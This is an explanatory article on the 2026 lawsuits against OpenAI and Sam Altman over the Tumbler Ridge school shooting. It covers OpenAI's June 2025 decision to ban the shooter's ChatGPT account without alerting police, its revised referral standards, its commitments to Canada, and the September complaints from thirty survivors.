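# The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits against OpenAI and Sam Altman, and the thirty plaintiffs who joined in September 2026

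## The shooting, the parties and the 37 lawsuits

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are a group of civil cases against OpenAI, the Californian company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They arise from a mass shooting on 10 February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a mining town of about 2,400 people in northern British Columbia, Canada. Relatives of the victims sued first, then students and staff who had been at the school, then the provincial government. All of them blame OpenAI for not telling the police when it shut down the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months before the attack. OpenAI admits this, but it disputes the plaintiffs' version of how it reached that decision and argues that it had no legal duty to warn anyone.

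### The attack and its toll

The shooter, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at the family home. She then drove to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, a school of 191 pupils that she had once attended, and killed five pupils and an education assistant before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured, two of them by gunfire. One of those two, Maya Gebala, then 12, survived with a catastrophic brain injury. Her mother has spoken publicly about the case since March.

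News reports put the number of dead at eight, or nine if they include the shooter. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) gives the lower figure and adds that six of the eight were children, counting the half-brother and the five pupils. Some of the earliest figures were too high because they included a wounded person who survived. Edelson PC (2026), the American law firm that represents the families, describes all eight as victims of a shooting at a school, although two of them died at home.

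### Who is suing, and when they sued

The litigation began in Canada. On 9 March, Maya's mother, Cia Edmonds, sued OpenAI on behalf of herself, Maya and Maya's sister, according to Lethbridge Herald's *Mother of wounded Maya Gebala sues OpenAI over mass shooting* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the family filed in the British Columbia Supreme Court. That is the province's main trial court, not its highest court.

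Seven weeks later, on 29 April, a joint Canadian and American legal team filed seven suits in California, and the Vancouver firm on the team announced that the Gebala family was withdrawing the Canadian case (Knight, 2026, *Seven Tumbler Ridge families file lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). The American lawyers said in a statement that their actions would "supersede" the earlier one (Daily Tribune, 2026, *OpenAI facing waves of lawsuits over mass shooting*). One reason the Vancouver firm gave for the move was that Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000.

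One of the seven suits is for Maya. *Tumbler Ridge victims' families sue OpenAI* (Sagan, 2026) reports that the other six are for the five pupils and the education assistant who died. The April suits therefore cover everyone killed at the school, but not the two deaths at the house.

The lawyers had promised more than two dozen further cases within weeks, but four months passed. On 2 September, thirty people who had been at the school that day each filed a complaint. They include students, teachers and a principal, according to Bond (2026) in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. Only the complaint of Deidre Rushlow, who teaches seventh grade, became public immediately. These plaintiffs are suing over what they themselves went through. Their Canadian lawyer, John Rice, describes them in Tumbler RidgeLines' *Thirty more lawsuits against OpenAI* as eyewitnesses to the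 killings and to the efforts to save the wounded.

At that point the province had not sued and was still considering its options. Nineteen days later its attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced a suit in California (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*), which brought the total to 38. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, counted 41 by 19 November, with the local school district among the plaintiffs. The figure of 37 covers the suits that individuals and families had brought by early September.

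| Date in 2026 | Plaintiffs | Court | Suits in California so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Maya Gebala, her mother and her sister | Supreme Court of British Columbia (family withdrawing the case as of 29 April) | 0 |
| 29 April | Families of Maya Gebala and of the six people killed at the school | US District Court, Northern District of California | 7 |
| 2 September | Thirty students and staff present at the shooting | Same | 37 |
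| 21 September | Province of British Columbia | Same | 38 |
| By 19 November | Further plaintiffs | Same | 41 |

### The defendants, the lawyers and what the plaintiffs want

The defendants are OpenAI's corporate entities and Altman personally, so a jury could order him to pay as well as the company. A chief executive is not liable for a company's wrongs just for running it, and the plaintiffs therefore have to show that Altman was personally involved. They allege that he approved the decision not to call the police. Chris Lehane, the OpenAI executive at the centre of the September allegations, is not a defendant. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that Lehane had no part in the decision.

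Two law firms represent the families and the thirty new plaintiffs. Jay Edelson of Edelson PC leads the case in the United States, and Rice, of the Vancouver firm Rice Parsons Leoni & Elliott, is lead counsel in Canada. In August 2025, Edelson PC filed what it calls the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI, for the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The firm works on contingency, so its clients pay nothing unless they recover money. Before September, Bond reports, NPR had found more than 30 suits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users, so the thirty new complaints nearly doubled the total in a day.

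In April, the families sued OpenAI and Altman for wrongful death, for negligence, and for aiding and abetting the shooter. They also brought product liability claims and a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. The thirty plaintiffs who joined in September make similar claims, though survivors cannot bring wrongful death claims on their own behalf.

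Rice has said his clients want OpenAI to hand over all the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, along with internal documents that would show why the company did not contact Canadian authorities. They also want compensatory damages, which make up for a loss, and punitive damages, which punish the defendant and deter others. Finally, they want an injunction, a court order requiring OpenAI to change its product and to report foreseeable, imminent violence to the police.

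### Separate suits before one judge

All the California suits are before Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley in San Francisco, in the federal trial court for the Northern District of California. The main claims rest on state law, but a federal court can hear such claims when foreign plaintiffs sue American defendants for more than $75,000.

Each plaintiff or family has its own complaint, so the suits are not a class action. In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and a single judgment binds the whole group. Here, each plaintiff or family can settle or continue regardless of what the others do, and a jury award to one family would not compensate anyone else. Separate suits make sense because the parents of a dead child and a teacher who survived have suffered very different losses, and a court would have to value each one separately.

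In practice the cases still move together, because the complaints overlap heavily and a legal question such as whether OpenAI had a duty to warn has the same answer for most of the plaintiffs. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September. In November, however, it asked Corley to throw out all 41 suits together. Corley has also treated them as a group. On 3 December she ordered the release of most of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations and, in a passage quoted by CP24, called the chatbot's responses to the shooter a central issue "in these cases". Her ruling covers access to the records and does not decide whether OpenAI did anything wrong.

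If the suits reach trial, Corley could try a few of the 41 cases first. Judges with many similar cases often do this so that both sides can see how juries react and what a claim may be worth. The plaintiffs in all seven April suits asked for a jury.

### How a US civil case proceeds

A civil case is a dispute over money or a court order. A defendant who loses is found "liable", not "guilty", and does not go to prison. The case passes through several stages, and the same allegation carries different weight at each.

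A lawsuit opens with a complaint, in which the plaintiff alleges what happened and sets out the legal claims that follow from it. The complaint is not proof, and the lawyer who signs it vouches only that its factual claims have supporting evidence or probably will after investigation. Plaintiffs use the phrase "on information and belief" for things they believe but do not know first-hand. Rushlow's lawyers used it for their claim about who at OpenAI decided against calling the police, which suggests that they inferred this and had no document showing it. Plaintiffs can replace the original with a first amended complaint, as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs did in autumn 2026, and the court then judges the newer version.

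A defendant can respond to a lawsuit with a motion to dismiss, which asks the court to end the case before trial. OpenAI has tried this on two grounds. Its September motions relied on forum non conveniens, the rule that lets a court dismiss a case because another country's courts are much better placed to hear it. A judge deciding that question can consider practical evidence, such as where the witnesses live. The November motion challenges the legal basis of the claims. To decide it, the judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether the law would then give the plaintiffs a remedy.

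The judge accepts the alleged facts as true but not the legal conclusions, so a plaintiff cannot get past this stage just by writing that OpenAI "was negligent". The complaint must allege enough specific facts to make the claim plausible.

A ruling at this stage will decide only whether the claims can go ahead, not whether the allegations are true. If Corley allows them, the plaintiffs may try to prove that someone at OpenAI overruled the safety staff. If she dismisses them, she will have found that the allegations would not be enough in law even if true. A judge can also allow some claims and dismiss others. The same court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, did this in a copyright case that the novelist Paul Tremblay and others brought against OpenAI in 2023. Its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part the Motions to Dismiss* dismissed some claims and let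 others proceed. Judges often give plaintiffs a chance to repair a claim that fails. The Tumbler Ridge cases were at this stage in early December 2026, and no court had yet ruled on whether the facts alleged against OpenAI are true.

Claims that survive go on to discovery, in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including damaging ones, and question witnesses under oath. This stage usually matters most for plaintiffs suing over a decision made inside a company, because the company holds nearly all the evidence. Discovery can be broad. Edelson PC notes that in January 2026, in a separate group of copyright cases, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the plaintiffs could use discovery to find out what the staff who reviewed the account wrote about it and who replied.

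After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The judge no longer assumes that the complaint's allegations are true, so a plaintiff has to point to testimony or documents from which a reasonable jury could find in his or her favour.

In his April letter to the town, Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", and a court can admit a defendant's own statement as evidence against that defendant. The plaintiffs will therefore need little more to prove that OpenAI did not alert police, but they will still have to prove the parts of their case that OpenAI disputes.

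At trial, the plaintiff must convince the jury that each element of a claim is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in criminal cases. Punitive damages are harder to win because California law requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. A jury could therefore find OpenAI careless and compensate the families, but still refuse the "historic" punitive award that Rice wants. The losing side can appeal.

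Most American civil cases end before reaching a jury, either by dismissal or, more often, by settlement. Defendants who settle commonly admit nothing, and a family that settled could receive a large payment without a court deciding whether its allegations were true.

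## How OpenAI handled the shooter's account

OpenAI's fullest public account of the case is a letter of 26 February 2026 to Evan Solomon, Canada's artificial intelligence minister. In three sentences about June 2025, Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, writes that an automated system detected the shooter's account, staff reviewed it, and OpenAI shut it down without calling the police. Only press reports and the plaintiffs' allegations describe what staff said to one another before the ban and who made the final decision.

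### The flag and the human review

ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI relies on software to pick out accounts for staff to review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), posted on 28 April, lists some of the tools: classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with known harmful ones. When the software flags an account, trained staff read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case for closer investigation.

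The post describes the system in April 2026, and details may have differed ten months earlier. But O'Leary's letter describes the same sequence for June 2025, and adds that reviewers had to decide both whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the account warranted a referral to the police. OpenAI's position is therefore that staff considered a referral and found that the case did not meet the standard for one.

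The letter leaves out what set off the flag. According to Bond, the complaint filed for Maya Gebala in April alleges that the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". The wording looks like the name of a monitoring category. If so, it describes the kind of content the software detected, and a person still had to judge whether the user was planning anything.

In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the shooter had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated whether to tell the police. An OpenAI spokeswoman confirmed that the company had banned the account and said the activity had not met its criteria for a report. Two months later, The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reported that some of those employees had recommended telling the police, but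 that leaders had overruled them by applying a "higher threshold".

The plaintiffs describe less of a debate. They allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, which reviews accounts flagged for possible violence, decided that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. The September complaints also allege that the global affairs team overruled that recommendation.

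A jury would see the two versions quite differently. If a dozen people disagreed and a manager sided with some of them, OpenAI can say it made a hard call in good faith. A manager who set aside the settled view of the company's own specialists would be much harder to defend. The Journal's report does not establish which version is right. The complaints add little independent support to the report, since they came later and the lawyers may have drawn on it.

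Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Bond that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that they define and apply the standards for referrals. He denied that politics or public relations play any part. In the remarks Bond quotes, he does not say whether some reviewers wanted to call the police.

Tim Marple, a former OpenAI employee who worked on its investigations team in 2024, has publicly sided with the plaintiffs. In NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), he said he was unsurprised by the company's failure to contact the authorities, and blamed "centralizing authority over safety". He was speaking about the company in general, and nothing he told NPR suggests first-hand knowledge of the June 2025 review.

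### Why the account fell short of the threshold

O'Leary explains the decision by writing that, based on what OpenAI could see at the time, "we did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold". OpenAI does not appear to have published the criteria that reviewers used in June 2025, so this phrase, written eight months later, is the closest thing to an official statement of the old standard.

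Read literally, the phrase sets three conditions. The danger had to be credible, meaning the user might really act. It had to be imminent. And the user had to be planning violence, not just talking or fantasizing about it. O'Leary does not say which condition was missing.

She writes that OpenAI later made its criteria "more flexible" because a user "may not discuss the target, means, and timing of planned violence" but might still be dangerous. OpenAI would have had little reason to make that change unless the old criteria gave a lot of weight to those details. So the reviewers probably saw violent scenarios that lacked at least one of them, such as a named target or a date. The internal messages that could confirm this inference are among the documents the plaintiffs want.

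The plaintiffs' account and OpenAI's may also conflict less than they seem to. The plaintiffs say the reviewers found "a credible threat", which does not specify timing, while OpenAI's stated test required the planning to be both credible and imminent. Both accounts could be accurate if the reviewers believed that this user might shoot people one day and someone else decided that this was not enough under the rules. The dispute would then be less about how dangerous the conversations looked and more about whether OpenAI's rule was sensible.

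OpenAI can argue that the eight months between June and the attack show that no attack was imminent in June. The plaintiffs can answer that under a rule that excludes credible threats because they are months away, police aren't alerted when they have the most time to act.

OpenAI had reasons to set a high threshold for reporting users to the police. People write violent fiction, ask about attacks in the news and vent their anger to a chatbot, and the April post says the company wants to allow much of this. A low threshold would send police to the homes of people who were never going to hurt anyone, because of conversations they thought were private. O'Leary calls referrals "complex, challenging decisions" for this reason. The privacy argument is weaker once staff have read the conversations and found them bad enough for a ban, but it still applies, because a police report exposes a user to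 far more than losing an account.

### The ban and the second account

Nobody disputes that OpenAI banned the shooter's account, but there is disagreement about what the ban achieved. The Gebala complaint alleges that OpenAI's leaders had a recommendation to notify the authorities and chose to deactivate the account instead.

A ban removes the user's access to the account and, at least in theory, to all of OpenAI's services. According to the April post, OpenAI can also ban the person's other accounts and take steps to detect and stop new ones. Users can appeal. The post also says that most bans, including those for violence, "happen directly between OpenAI and the user". After an ordinary ban, then, only the user knows that OpenAI has noticed something. The shooter was 17 at the time.

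She opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT, which OpenAI also admits. O'Leary writes that the company already had a system for identifying people who return after a ban, but that it failed to catch her. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. This suggests that staff found it by searching for her name, which they had no reason to do before the attack. The letter does not say when she opened the account or how much she used it.

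According to NPR, the April suits also blame OpenAI for failing to act on the second account. OpenAI says it did not know the account existed. Both can be true if OpenAI failed to detect the account, and the question would then be how hard it should have been to spot a returning user whom staff had already reviewed for possible violence. If discovery showed that anyone at OpenAI had seen the second account before February, the case against the company would become much stronger, because it would have had another chance to call the police.

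The plaintiffs also allege, but have not proved, that OpenAI told banned users how to return. If they prove it, a jury may conclude that the ban was never a serious safety measure, which would weaken any argument that OpenAI dealt with the danger by removing the user. The April post describes the opposite policy. The shooter's return shows that the policy failed at least once, but not that OpenAI invited her back.

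### What changed in the referral standard

O'Leary defended the June decision in her letter, but she also wrote that under OpenAI's new protocol "we would refer the account banned in June 2025" if the company discovered it today. The published wording has changed as follows.

| Period | What could lead to a referral | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | "Credible and imminent planning" | O’Leary, looking back in February 2026 |
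| Autumn 2025 | A reviewer's finding that the user is an imminent threat to others, which staff "can" report | Gizmodo, a technology news site, describing an OpenAI post |
| By 26 February 2026 | "An imminent and credible risk", even if the user has not discussed target, means and timing | O’Leary |
| Since 28 April 2026 | "An imminent and credible risk of harm to others", with the same flexibility | OpenAI |

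The clearest change is from "planning" to "risk", so reviewers no longer need to find the outline of a plan. In the April post, OpenAI also states the rule more firmly than the one Gizmodo described: when conversations meet the standard, "we notify law enforcement". Before that happens, staff investigate cases that show signs of serious real-world harm in more depth and assess the risk using what OpenAI calls structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI has not published the criteria, so outsiders cannot check how they would apply to a particular conversation.

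The standard still includes the word "imminent", which neither the letter nor the post defines. This makes O'Leary's statement about the June account harder to interpret. If the conversations showed no imminent danger in 2025, they would show none today, unless OpenAI now reads the word more loosely or thinks the reviewers misjudged the case. She also wrote 16 days after the attack, while ministers were demanding changes, and it is easy to say after a shooting that one would have reported the shooter. The statement is still awkward for OpenAI because it means that, by the company's own account, the conversations contained enough to justify calling the police under a standard it could have adopted earlier.

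It is unclear exactly when OpenAI adopted the new standard. O'Leary said on 26 February that the company had brought in outside experts "several months ago" and changed its protocol "over the past several months", which suggests that the work began well before the shooting on 10 February. Global News, a Canadian broadcaster, asked more than once for the date of the changes and got no answer.

The date matters because, if the new criteria were in force before the attack, a review of accounts OpenAI had already banned for violence could have turned up the shooter's, and the company says it would then have gone to the police. The date also affects what evidence the plaintiffs can use. Federal evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from using a safety improvement made after an injury to prove negligence, because courts do not want to discourage companies from fixing things. The rule does not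 cover changes made before the injury, so a new protocol from late 2025 would be easier for the plaintiffs to put in front of a jury than one from mid-February.

OpenAI has also added measures that stop short of a police report. In autumn 2025 it introduced parental controls. If software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress in a teenager, OpenAI may alert a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's. These controls did not exist when the shooter's account came up for review, and they are meant more for teenagers in crisis than for those who threaten other people. The April post promised to let adults name a trusted contact for OpenAI to notify when they may need support. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company said on 30 October that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which a user seems to be fixating on violence,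 and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats.

### The promises to Canada

O'Leary wrote the letter under pressure from the Canadian government. Two days earlier, on 24 February, OpenAI representatives had met Solomon and the ministers for justice, public safety and culture in Ottawa. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that Solomon complained of a lack of "concrete changes" and that Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened legislation unless the company moved quickly.

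OpenAI made four commitments. First, it would keep strengthening its referral criteria with the help of the Canadian government and experts, and would work on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". Second, it would set up direct points of contact with Canadian police. Third, ChatGPT would direct users in distress to help in their country or region. Fourth, OpenAI would improve its detection of people who return after a ban, prioritizing the most dangerous. It would also periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence.

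The direct line to the police was the easiest of these to deliver and the least relevant to what had gone wrong. It speeds up a referral once OpenAI has decided to make one, and in June 2025 OpenAI decided not to. Changes to the criteria and to the detection of returning users address the two failures more directly, but are much harder for outsiders to check.

Solomon was not satisfied, and said the next day that the company had given no "detailed plan for how these commitments will be implemented in practice" (Global News, 2026). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the changes "cold comfort" to those affected, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet. Eby had already asked the federal government to write rules on when AI companies must contact the police. CIPPIC, a public-interest technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, later called the lack of such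 rules a "reporting gap" and argued that restricting who can use chatbots would not close it.

Solomon met Altman on 4 March. In a statement quoted in Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*, the minister said Altman had agreed to a direct contact with the RCMP and to protocols for sending people in distress to local services. CKOM, a Saskatchewan radio station, reports that Altman also agreed to provide a report on the new systems for identifying high-risk offenders.

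The most consequential item was a review of accounts OpenAI had flagged in the past. Solomon said he had asked the company to apply its new standard to them, and that Altman had confirmed it was doing so. Any case that met the standard would go to the RCMP. The review would address the worry that there were other accounts like the shooter's. But BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that a company spokesperson, asked about the meeting, listed other steps and did not specifically confirm the review. OpenAI does not appear to have said since then how many old cases it reopened or whether it referred any of them.

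Solomon also asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body that studies the risks of advanced AI, to examine OpenAI's model and advise his office. On 10 April he said that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). He also recalled telling the company to "protect our children or the hammer comes down", iNFOnews reports. The written protocols would let the institute judge whether OpenAI's current rules make sense, but it would also need the records of the June 2025 case to find out why the company did not take that case further. The institute does not appear to have published any findings by early December.

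Altman apologized to the town by letter in the week before the families filed their California suits. He wrote that the company would keep "working with all levels of government" to prevent a repeat, but he did not concede that the law required a report. The company published its safety post a few days later, the night before the families sued.

OpenAI's relations with Canadian authorities have since worsened. In September an American journalist published some of the shooter's conversations, and Ottawa said they raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026). British Columbia sued that month, claiming that OpenAI never delivered the reforms it had promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The allegation is sweeping, given that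 OpenAI had published a revised referral standard in April.

OpenAI is also resisting one of the few outside inquiries that could force it to hand over records. British Columbia's privacy commissioner, who is independent of the provincial government, is investigating and has ordered the company to produce documents related to the shooting. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order. The challenge is hard to reconcile with the company's February promise of more transparency, though a company can have sound legal reasons to contest such an order, including the limits of a provincial regulator's powers over a business in California.

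### How many users OpenAI reports to the police

OpenAI has released one figure for its own referrals. In a post of 30 October, it said it had made more than 200 to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or just over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that this number is of little use because the post does not break it down by country or agency, or give the number of referrals that led to an arrest. The post also gives no figure for an earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell whether the looser criteria produced more referrals. It doesn't give the number of users or conversations the referrals came from either.

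OpenAI says that the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and linked to news reports of two cases, one of them about cyberstalking in Florida. In the other, according to Rijo, OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer says he is not guilty and complains that OpenAI handed over the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

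The Brazilian case shows that OpenAI can act on an account like this, even across a border, when it decides to. It also shows the harm a mistaken referral could do, since a man lost his freedom for nearly two months before any trial. Two selected examples cannot establish how often the other referrals were justified.

OpenAI publishes more about requests for user data from police and other government agencies than about referrals, in which it contacts the police on its own initiative. The two are easy to confuse. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 requests in the first half of 2026 for data other than the content of conversations, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI reported 224, 75 and 10. The numbers roughly doubled or tripled between the two periods, but they measure governments' interest in ChatGPT users, not how readily OpenAI calls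 the police.

The same page gives a count of 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, but no count of accounts that OpenAI flagged or banned for violence. Reports of child abuse material are easy to count because American law requires companies to report what they find, and the reports go through one central channel. Referrals over violence are made at OpenAI's discretion and go to many different police forces. The company must still keep track of them, since it gave a total for the third quarter.

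OpenAI may release more figures in early 2027, in the first of its promised six-monthly Community Safety Reports, which will cover July to December 2026. It says the report will explain how it detects, investigates and responds to possible violence, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". According to Rijo, the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. The reporting period also begins a year after the June 2025 review, so the first report need not include the months in which OpenAI closed the shooter's case and rewrote its standard.

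## The thirty complaints of September 2026

The thirty plaintiffs who sued on 2 September were at the school during the shooting and survived, nearly all without a gunshot wound. Their complaints go further than the April complaints in alleging who at OpenAI decided not to call the police. The new plaintiffs also face an obstacle of their own, because California law limits who can recover money for psychological harm.

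### Who the plaintiffs are

Deidre Rushlow taught English and humanities to seventh-graders. In *Statement of Deidre Rushlow* (2026), she writes that this was her first official year as a teacher, at the school she had once attended. According to the parts of her complaint that Global News quotes, she locked her classroom door when the shooting began and pulled the pupils who were with her under her desk. The shooter found the door locked and fired through it. From under the desk, Rushlow phoned the library, where she had sent other pupils with her educational assistant, Shannda Aviugana-Durand. Aviugana-Durand and several of those pupils died there.

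Another complaint describes a 16-year-old boy in a science classroom next to the library. Shots came through the classroom door. His teacher went out, came back carrying a badly wounded younger pupil, and moved everyone into a storage closet that shared a wall with the library. The boy watched the teacher try to save the girl until she stopped breathing. CFJC Today's *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026) has an account probably from the same boy. In it, the teacher performs CPR for 45 minutes while other pupils pick up whatever they can find to defend themselves, and the boy has to step over a victim's body to leave the school.

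A 13-year-old plaintiff was in the library and played dead after seeing the shooter kill classmates, according to an Al Jazeera story republished by Hiru News, a Sri Lankan outlet. The group also includes a principal, a teacher who was in the same classroom as her nephew, and siblings who were separated during the attack and each feared the other had died.

No jury has heard these accounts of the attack, but OpenAI has little reason to contest them, because its defence is about what it knew and what the law required. The plaintiffs can describe the attack at first hand, but they have no such knowledge of what happened inside OpenAI. Rushlow writes that people there "recognized the shooting was going to happen" and belong in prison, though a civil court could not send them there. Her lawyers make the narrower claim that reviewers saw a credible threat and wanted to report it.

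### Why they sued in September

The day after the filing, Premier David Eby said that the new suits were the result of OpenAI walking away from mediation, and he called its withdrawal inexcusable and disgraceful, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Mediation, in which a neutral person helps the two sides look for a settlement, is normally voluntary and confidential, so either side can leave without giving a reason. In his reported remarks, Eby did not say when the talks ended, who took part or what anyone offered.

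OpenAI did not immediately respond to the charge and does not appear to have responded since. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that week that the company would "continue to engage in good faith", but he was referring to the litigation.

The lawyers had already said in April that they would file "in waves", Digital Journal reported, so failed talks could explain the timing of the September suits but not the decision to sue. Holding off while the two sides talked would account for the four-month gap. The lawyers were not up against a legal deadline, because California generally gives people two years to sue over a personal injury and gives children longer.

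Eby also had a stake in the dispute, and his government filed its own lawsuit against OpenAI less than three weeks later. In a Government of British Columbia (2026) statement on the day of the filing, Attorney General Niki Sharma said that OpenAI had made "no meaningful efforts to address the harm" to those affected. She added that it was not too late for the company to show commitment to the town.

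Jay Edelson said in an interview that his clients in the new cases were not seeking out-of-court settlements and "want a jury to hear what happened" (CP24, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors launch 30 new lawsuits against tech company OpenAI*, 2026). That fits poorly with Eby's suggestion that mediation would have spared them a lawsuit, unless they changed their minds when the talks failed. His statement may also be a bargaining position, since a defendant tends to offer more when it believes the other side will go to trial.

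### The allegation against Lehane and Altman

The families who sued in April had already claimed that OpenAI's leaders overruled the safety staff. The September plaintiffs blame the global affairs team, which handles public policy, political relations and public relations. Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist, heads the team.

The April suits already included the aiding and abetting claim, as Bond notes, although coverage of the September filings could give the impression that it is new.

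Rushlow's lawyers infer Lehane's involvement from what they allege is OpenAI's usual practice. They allege that Lehane and Altman approve decisions about whether to report users to the police and that, "as a result", the decision about this account came from outside the safety team. They plead on information and belief that it was made "by Lehane himself, or by someone in his chain of command", and that Altman ratified it. If Lehane and Altman did not normally approve referrals, the claim about June 2025 would need other support.

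Federal courts in California generally accept allegations on information and belief when only the defendant has the facts, or when other known facts make the inference plausible. The plaintiffs have a good argument because outsiders cannot know who closed a case inside OpenAI. But they still need some basis for suspecting Lehane's department rather than, say, the legal department. The words "or by someone in his chain of command" also show that they do not know which person it was.

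The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI acted as it did because it put its image ahead of safety. MLex's *OpenAI puts image over safety, new lawsuits contend in Canadian mass shooting* (2026) quotes an allegation that Altman and his team "knew what silence meant for the citizens of Tumbler Ridge". In a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, the plaintiffs say that if the company considered the risk of deaths at all, it treated them as "an acceptable cost of protecting the corporate brand". The plaintiffs have not publicly produced any message or witness that supports these claims about what executives were thinking.

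It is also unclear how silence would have protected OpenAI's image. A report to the RCMP could have stayed confidential, and if the police had stopped an attack, the company would have looked good. Edelson told Bond that Lehane was concerned about the fallout "if this becomes public". Presumably Edelson means that if a referral had made the news, users would have learned that OpenAI staff read some of their conversations, and everyone else would have learned that people discuss killing with ChatGPT. That is a possible motive, but it would be hard to separate from a genuine concern for privacy. If an employee wrote that users would be furious to learn that their chats had gone to the police, a jury could read the message as evidence of either.

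The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI took extra security precautions at its offices after threats against employees, while executives ignored the safety team's appeals to call the police, according to iPhone in Canada's *Tumbler Ridge School Shooting Victims Hit OpenAI With 30 Lawsuits* (2026). The contrast could be powerful in front of a jury. It proves less about the June decision, because a company that learns of a threat to its own building already knows the target and can hire guards without anyone's permission.

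The quoted parts of the complaints call the threat credible but do not call it imminent. The Vancouver law firm's press statement, as CP24 quotes it, goes further and describes "a credible threat of imminent gun violence". If OpenAI's reviewers used the word "imminent", that would seriously undermine the company's explanation for not referring the account, but the statement does not quote them. The firm's John Rice also said that the attack was predictable "based on what we understand the shooter to have discussed", which suggests that he had not read the full conversations.

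Who made the decision matters legally. Ratifying someone else's act generally means approving it with knowledge of the important facts, and Altman's apology in April 2026 does not show that he knew about the account in June 2025. Who decided also affects punitive damages against the company, because in California an employer generally owes them for an employee's conduct only if an officer, a director or a "managing agent" (someone with real power over company policy) took part in that conduct or approved it. If a mid-level manager closed the case without telling anyone senior, the plaintiffs could still win compensation for negligence, but punitive damages would be much harder to get.

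### Kwon's denial and the evidence that could test it

Kwon rejected the allegation on the day of the filing. He told Bond it was "absolutely false to say Chris Lehane was involved with our original referral decision". He also denied that the investigators, who report to him, answer to Lehane "in any way". He called it "completely untrue" that the people making these decisions do not prioritize safety, and accused one of the plaintiffs' lawyers of making false claims about people who were not involved.

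CFJC Today quotes a longer version of the statement, in which Kwon says that software leaves the hardest calls to people, who work within standards meant to limit their discretion. Their judgment "is not infallible", he adds. In CFJC Today's version, staff apply "hard-to-define standards", while Bond's version reads "work hard to define standards". Bond's wording makes more sense in context, and it does not admit that the rules were vague, as CFJC Today's seems to.

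The denial is specific enough for evidence to contradict it, and Kwon is in a position to know who reports to him. He also has an interest in defending his own department. In the reported remarks, he does not say who made the final decision, whether anyone else in global affairs saw the case, or whether Altman approved the result. The plaintiffs' allegation covers Lehane's subordinates as well as Lehane, so part of it could survive even if Kwon is right about Lehane. A jury would probably give it little weight, though, if the evidence showed only that one of Lehane's junior staff was copied on an email.

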